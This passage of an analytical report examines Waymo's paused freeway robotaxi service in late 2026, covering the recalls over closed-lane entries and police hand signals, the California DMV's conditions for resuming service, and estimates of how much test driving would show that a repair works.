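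#### Nowhere to stop

When a robotaxi on a surface street can't determine how to proceed, it can stop as a last resort and get help from a remote worker. It may block a lane and annoy people, but it is unlikely to kill anyone. On a freeway, a car stopped in a traffic lane is a serious hazard. Cars usually stop on the shoulder instead, but in a construction zone the shoulder may be closed, missing or full of equipment.

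A car also travels farther on a freeway while it waits for remote help. If a worker takes ten seconds to look at the camera images and answer, a car going 65 miles an hour will have traveled more than 900 feet. It has to keep driving on its own best guess until the answer arrives.

With nowhere to stop and no quick help, the software may also be more inclined to treat an empty closed lane as a refuge.

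### Waymo's reply and the case against caution

Waymo has not publicly answered the argument that freeways are harder than it expected, but it came close to accepting that argument in its statement on the November recalls. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that a spokesperson told Gizmodo the recalls were standard steps in refining the technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments". One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, so Waymo now seems to count freeways among those environments.

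The spokesperson added that "the data confirms that we're making roads safer" by reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. That claim is well supported for surface streets, but the data do not cover freeways. It also does not address the recall over closed freeway lanes, because a sober and attentive human rarely mistakes a coned-off work zone for an open lane.

A stronger objection is that caution can also get people hurt. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that people overrate their own driving and so hold back vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Waymo makes a similar case on its hub, citing a finding from research by the RAND Corporation that deploying automated cars early prevents more injuries than waiting for nearly perfect ones. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways,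 riders who switch to a human driver during the pause face a higher risk.

The argument would be strong against a ban on the whole service, but it is weak against a freeway pause, which would probably cause few extra crashes. If a tenth of Waymo's driving was on freeways, the pause removes about 400,000 freeway miles a week. Even if human drivers took over all of those miles, and Waymo would have driven them without a crash, the estimated human rate implies about one extra serious crash every six months. A single Waymo hitting a road crew at 65 miles an hour would cancel the benefit of avoiding that crash.

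## The November recalls and the conditions for return

Waymo filed two software recalls with NHTSA on Thursday 19 November 2026, eight days into the pause, and announced them the next day. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo has not yet finished a repair for it. The other covers junctions where a person directs traffic, and Waymo finished that repair before filing. Rivers reports that each recall applies to all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

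In a statement that Wilkins quotes, Waymo called both recalls "voluntary", meaning that NHTSA did not order them. If Waymo met the five-day reporting deadline, it decided on the recalls no earlier than 12 November, the day after the pause began.

### Eleven more closed-lane entries

The closed-lane recall (NHTSA number 26E-086) followed 11 cases in which Waymo vehicles entered closed lanes. Eight happened between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

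Waymo's cars entered closed lanes about as often in the autumn as in the spring, with 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period. The June repair may still have helped, because the cars may have driven more freeway miles or met more closures in the autumn. But a repair that worked well should have produced a much bigger drop.

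Waymo lists no entries for August or September, although Engadget reported that freeway rides began to return on 29 July. Waymo restored access gradually, so the cars may have driven few freeway miles in those months. A later software release could have brought the fault back, or Waymo may have started its count on 1 October.

Unlike the June recall, the new one covers the sixth-generation system in the Ojai vans. According to Wilkins, both generations were involved in the autumn entries. Waymo therefore can't solve the problem by replacing its older cars.

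Waymo described the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". (Wilkins attributes these words to the California DMV, but they come from the recall report.) In June, Waymo had blamed the software for giving too much priority to other freeway hazards, failing to recognise construction zones, or both. The November description still includes a recognition failure but doesn't mention priorities. It also refers to closed lanes in general, and police close lanes for crashes and debris as well as roadworks. If Waymo chose the broader term deliberately, its next repair has to handle closures without construction zones.

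On average, a Waymo entered a closed freeway lane every three or four days. In a public statement reported by Claims Journal, Waymo said the entries occur in "unusual circumstances". They may be a small share of the closures its cars pass, but Waymo has not published that figure.

The autumn entries bring the year's total to 24, with no reported collisions. That is still too few entries to rule out a rate of one collision in every ten.

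### 5 November or 9 November

The DMV says three Waymos entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Waymo's recall report describes three cars entering coned-off freeway lanes on 9 November. Either these are two events, or one of the dates is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that they are the same event. The number of cars matches, and KQED placed the DMV's incidents in the week of 9 November. The DMV's public statement also doesn't mention any entry on the 9th, though one two days before the order would have strengthened its case.

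Two separate events are somewhat more likely. The DMV dated the Burlingame incident 5 November and the Interstate 280 incident the following day. Waymo placed its three-car entry after a software change it had made on 6 November, and it could check that sequence against the cars' own records. Both accounts can be correct, because 5 November falls within the period of the first eight entries. In that case the Burlingame cars would be three of the eight, and the public knows nothing about the other five. The DMV may not have heard about the 9 November entry when it wrote its order.

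The total is 11 on either reading, but the date matters more for explaining when Waymo left the freeways. The company took six days to stop freeway rides counting from Burlingame, but only two counting from 9 November, close to the single day it took in May. If the count starts on 9 November, Waymo might have paused the rides soon even without the order, at least in the Bay Area. The order is still the likelier trigger because it came on the same day as the pause.

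### The software change of 6 November

On 6 November, before the pause, Waymo responded to the autumn entries by updating its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report. Three cars still drove into closed lanes on 9 November.

The word "exposure" suggests the change was meant to keep cars away from closures, for example by routing them around roads with planned work. As in the spring, this would not help a car that meets a closure missing from the list.

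The three cars may also have been running the old software. In June, Waymo took 13 days to install its repair on every car, so an update that began rolling out on 6 November might not have reached the whole fleet by the 9th. Waymo has not said whether these three cars had received the update.

Either explanation weakens Waymo's case in California. If the cars had the update, it failed within three days. If they didn't, Waymo was letting them drive on freeways without it despite having eight recent entries in its records, though it may not yet have found them all.

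### A recall without a repair

Waymo's remedy is to keep the cars off the freeways until it finishes a repair. Rivers compares this to the company's recall over flooded roads earlier in 2026, when it also restricted where the cars could go while it worked on the software.

In the flood recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, and every affected vehicle had the changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter. The agency then told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report, as federal procedure requires. Waymo will presumably have to do the same for closed lanes. It submitted an amended version of its June report on 2 July, 20 days after the original, and the next amendment may contain the first public description of the new repair.

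NHTSA does not have to approve the repair before freeway rides return. It can investigate afterwards whether a repair worked, which it calls a recall query. It has opened one into Waymo's school-bus fix. Claims Journal reports that this query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. NHTSA has not announced a similar query about the June repair for construction zones, though 11 entries after a completed repair would be an obvious reason to open one.

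### When the car loses sight of the officer

The other recall concerns a failure on surface streets, where Waymo still carries passengers. Police officers and other emergency workers sometimes direct traffic by hand, after a power cut or near a big event, and drivers must then obey their signals instead of the lights and signs.

In the case that led to the recall, a Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction. Something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The press reports do not say where or when the collision happened, what the car hit, or what blocked its view.

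The officer probably signalled the car to stop, it stopped, and a passing vehicle then blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would remember the signal and wait. Software that responds only to what its sensors detect at that moment may treat the officer as gone and go back to obeying the traffic lights. If the light is green, the car moves off while the officer is still signalling it to stop. To fix this, the software must keep following the instruction when the officer is out of view, until the officer gives a new signal or has clearly left.

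Storing an officer's instruction creates a new problem, because a car that keeps it for too long will stay stopped at a junction after the officer has gone. Waymo has not disclosed how its software determines when an instruction has expired.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan treats the fault as part of a broader problem. He argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people wave each other through and improvise an order when the traffic lights fail. He asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if a police detour leads to a highway it isn't allowed to use. Since 11 November, a California officer who directed a Waymo onto a freeway ramp would force it to disobey either the officer or the DMV.

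A software update resolves only the recall over directed traffic. Hogan mistakenly treats the two recalls as a single one that the update resolves. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, the same day as its change for closed lanes, and both may have been part of one release.

Waymo stopped freeway rides in five markets because of the fault with no reported collision, but did not interrupt service over the fault that caused one. Speed and timing explain most of the difference. The fault that caused a collision affected cars pulling away from a stop at a junction, when they are moving slowly, and Waymo already had a repair for it when it filed the recall.

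### What the DMV wants to see

DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told the Associated Press that the agency will keep its restriction in place until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems behind the order through "effective corrective actions".

Another summary of the DMV's position sets a broader test. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to three kinds of situation:

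- construction zones,
- emergency vehicles, and
- other roadway situations within the cars' operational design domain.

The DMV will then review Waymo's corrective measures and decide whether freeway driving can safely resume. If it finds that there are still deficiencies, the restriction will remain in place.

The closed-lane recall deals with the first of these. The second probably refers to the traffic break on I-280, where a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars and, Rivers writes, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Neither recall seems to cover that behaviour, because the officers had not coned off a lane and the recall over directed traffic is about junctions. Waymo has not said whether its unfinished repair includes traffic breaks. If it doesn't, Waymo could complete the work on both recalls without doing everything the DMV asked for.

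"Other roadway situations" has no clear limit, because the operational design domain covers everything the cars are supposed to handle. If the DMV applied the phrase literally, Waymo would have to justify its freeway driving again. The DMV probably won't, because Groveman tied the restriction to the deficiencies that caused it. But the phrase still allows the DMV to ask about any new problem that emerges during the review.

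The DMV has given no timeline for its decision, according to Potter. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that under rules in force since 1 July, the DMV can suspend or revoke a company's permits for repeated or severe violations. Waymo could therefore lose more than its freeway service if its cars return to freeways a second time and again enter a closed lane, which gives it good reason to submit a repair that works, even if that takes longer.

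### How much driving would prove a repair

The DMV has not published how many miles Waymo's cars must drive, or how many closures they must pass, without a mistake. The autumn entries can be used to estimate roughly how much road evidence would be convincing.

Waymo's cars made 11 entries in 40 days. If the repaired cars then made none in similar conditions, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that it had halved the rate only after enough driving for the old software to have produced about six entries, by the same rule of thumb that applies to crash rates. To claim a tenfold reduction, it would need enough driving for the old software to have produced about 30.

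| What Waymo wants to show | Entries expected at the old rate | Days of driving at the autumn scale, with no entries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate has fallen by half | 6 | 22 |
| The rate has fallen by four-fifths | 15 | 55 |
| The rate has fallen by nine-tenths | 30 | 109 |

The real requirement is probably higher, because entries come in clusters and a quiet month may be luck. Waymo also can't drive on this scale in California, where the order allows freeway driving only for tests with an autonomous specialist behind the wheel. Matching a commercial service's mileage that way would take a great many specialists.

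Road agencies announce much of their night work in advance, so Waymo can send test cars to one closure after another instead of waiting to come across them. If a car heads for the cones, the test driver can take over, and Waymo can count the takeover as a failure without endangering a road crew. Waymo can also replay the 11 entries in simulation to check whether the new software stays in the open lanes. It can collect this evidence in weeks, and the DMV will probably have to rely on it.

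Waymo already had 13 recorded entries to learn from in June, and it tested the repaired cars on freeways for about a month before customers returned. That was not enough to prevent the autumn entries. The DMV would be justified in asking how the new tests differ from the summer's, especially whether they include closures that the engineers did not use to develop the repair.

### Why other states could reopen sooner

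Waymo's own decision is the only reported reason its cars are off the freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas, so the company could sell freeway rides there without first satisfying the California DMV.

Waymo has not said that it will reopen those markets first. In its fullest statement, Waymo said it was working with the DMV "and other state officials diligently and responsibly to resume freeway operations". The statement doesn't distinguish between markets or give any dates. Waymo said it had restricted the markets outside California to evaluate its performance, and it has not published a result.

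The recall limits how much sooner freeway rides could resume in other states than in California. It covers the whole fleet, including the cars in Phoenix, and the restriction on freeway driving is the interim remedy. Waymo is very unlikely to resume driverless freeway rides in Arizona before it has a repair, because that would remove the only protection against a defect it had just reported to NHTSA. A repair is therefore the first condition for a return in every state, and California adds the DMV's review.

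Once the repair exists, Waymo would have a practical reason to start outside California. It can't run driverless tests on California's freeways, even without passengers, but no known order stops it from running them around Phoenix. A few weeks of driverless driving there would show how the cars perform without a specialist on board to correct mistakes, and Waymo could then show the results to the DMV.

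Starting in Phoenix is also risky, because if a Waymo car entered a closed lane in Arizona, it would count against the company in the DMV's review. Waymo might hold back everywhere until California regulators are satisfied. Phoenix still looks like the most likely place for the first rides, because Waymo knows it best and reopened freeways there first in the summer.

In July the Bay Area was only days behind, Barmann reported. The gap is likely to be longer this time because the DMV has to review the repair before the Bay Area and Los Angeles can reopen. In the summer, Waymo apparently decided both dates itself.

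### Where things stood in early December

On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the closed-lane repair and that its cars remained off the freeways. By 5 December, the 24th day of the pause, neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a change. Waymo had not publicly described the repair, and there were no reports that it had submitted its evidence to the DMV.

One way to judge whether this is slow is to compare it with the May pause. The table shows the number of days from 19 May, when Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving, and the date the November pause reaches the same length.

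| Step in the May pause | Days after it began | Same length in the November pause |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo files the recall report | 24 | 5 December |
| Waymo starts installing the repair | 28 | 9 December |
| Cars begin to return to freeways | 37 | 18 December |
| Every driverless car has the repair | 41 | 22 December |
| Paying riders return in Phoenix | 71 | 21 January 2027 |

Waymo filed its closed-lane recall after eight days, compared with 24 in the spring. It had no repair by 5 December, but that was not yet late compared with the spring, when Waymo began installing the new software four weeks into the pause.

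These dates are not a forecast. Waymo could be quicker because it has already studied this fault once and has records of 24 entries. It could also be slower, because its changes in April, June and early November did not stop the entries, and what remains may be the hardest part of the problem. In California, the DMV's review adds to the engineering time, so 71 days looks more like a minimum than a typical length.
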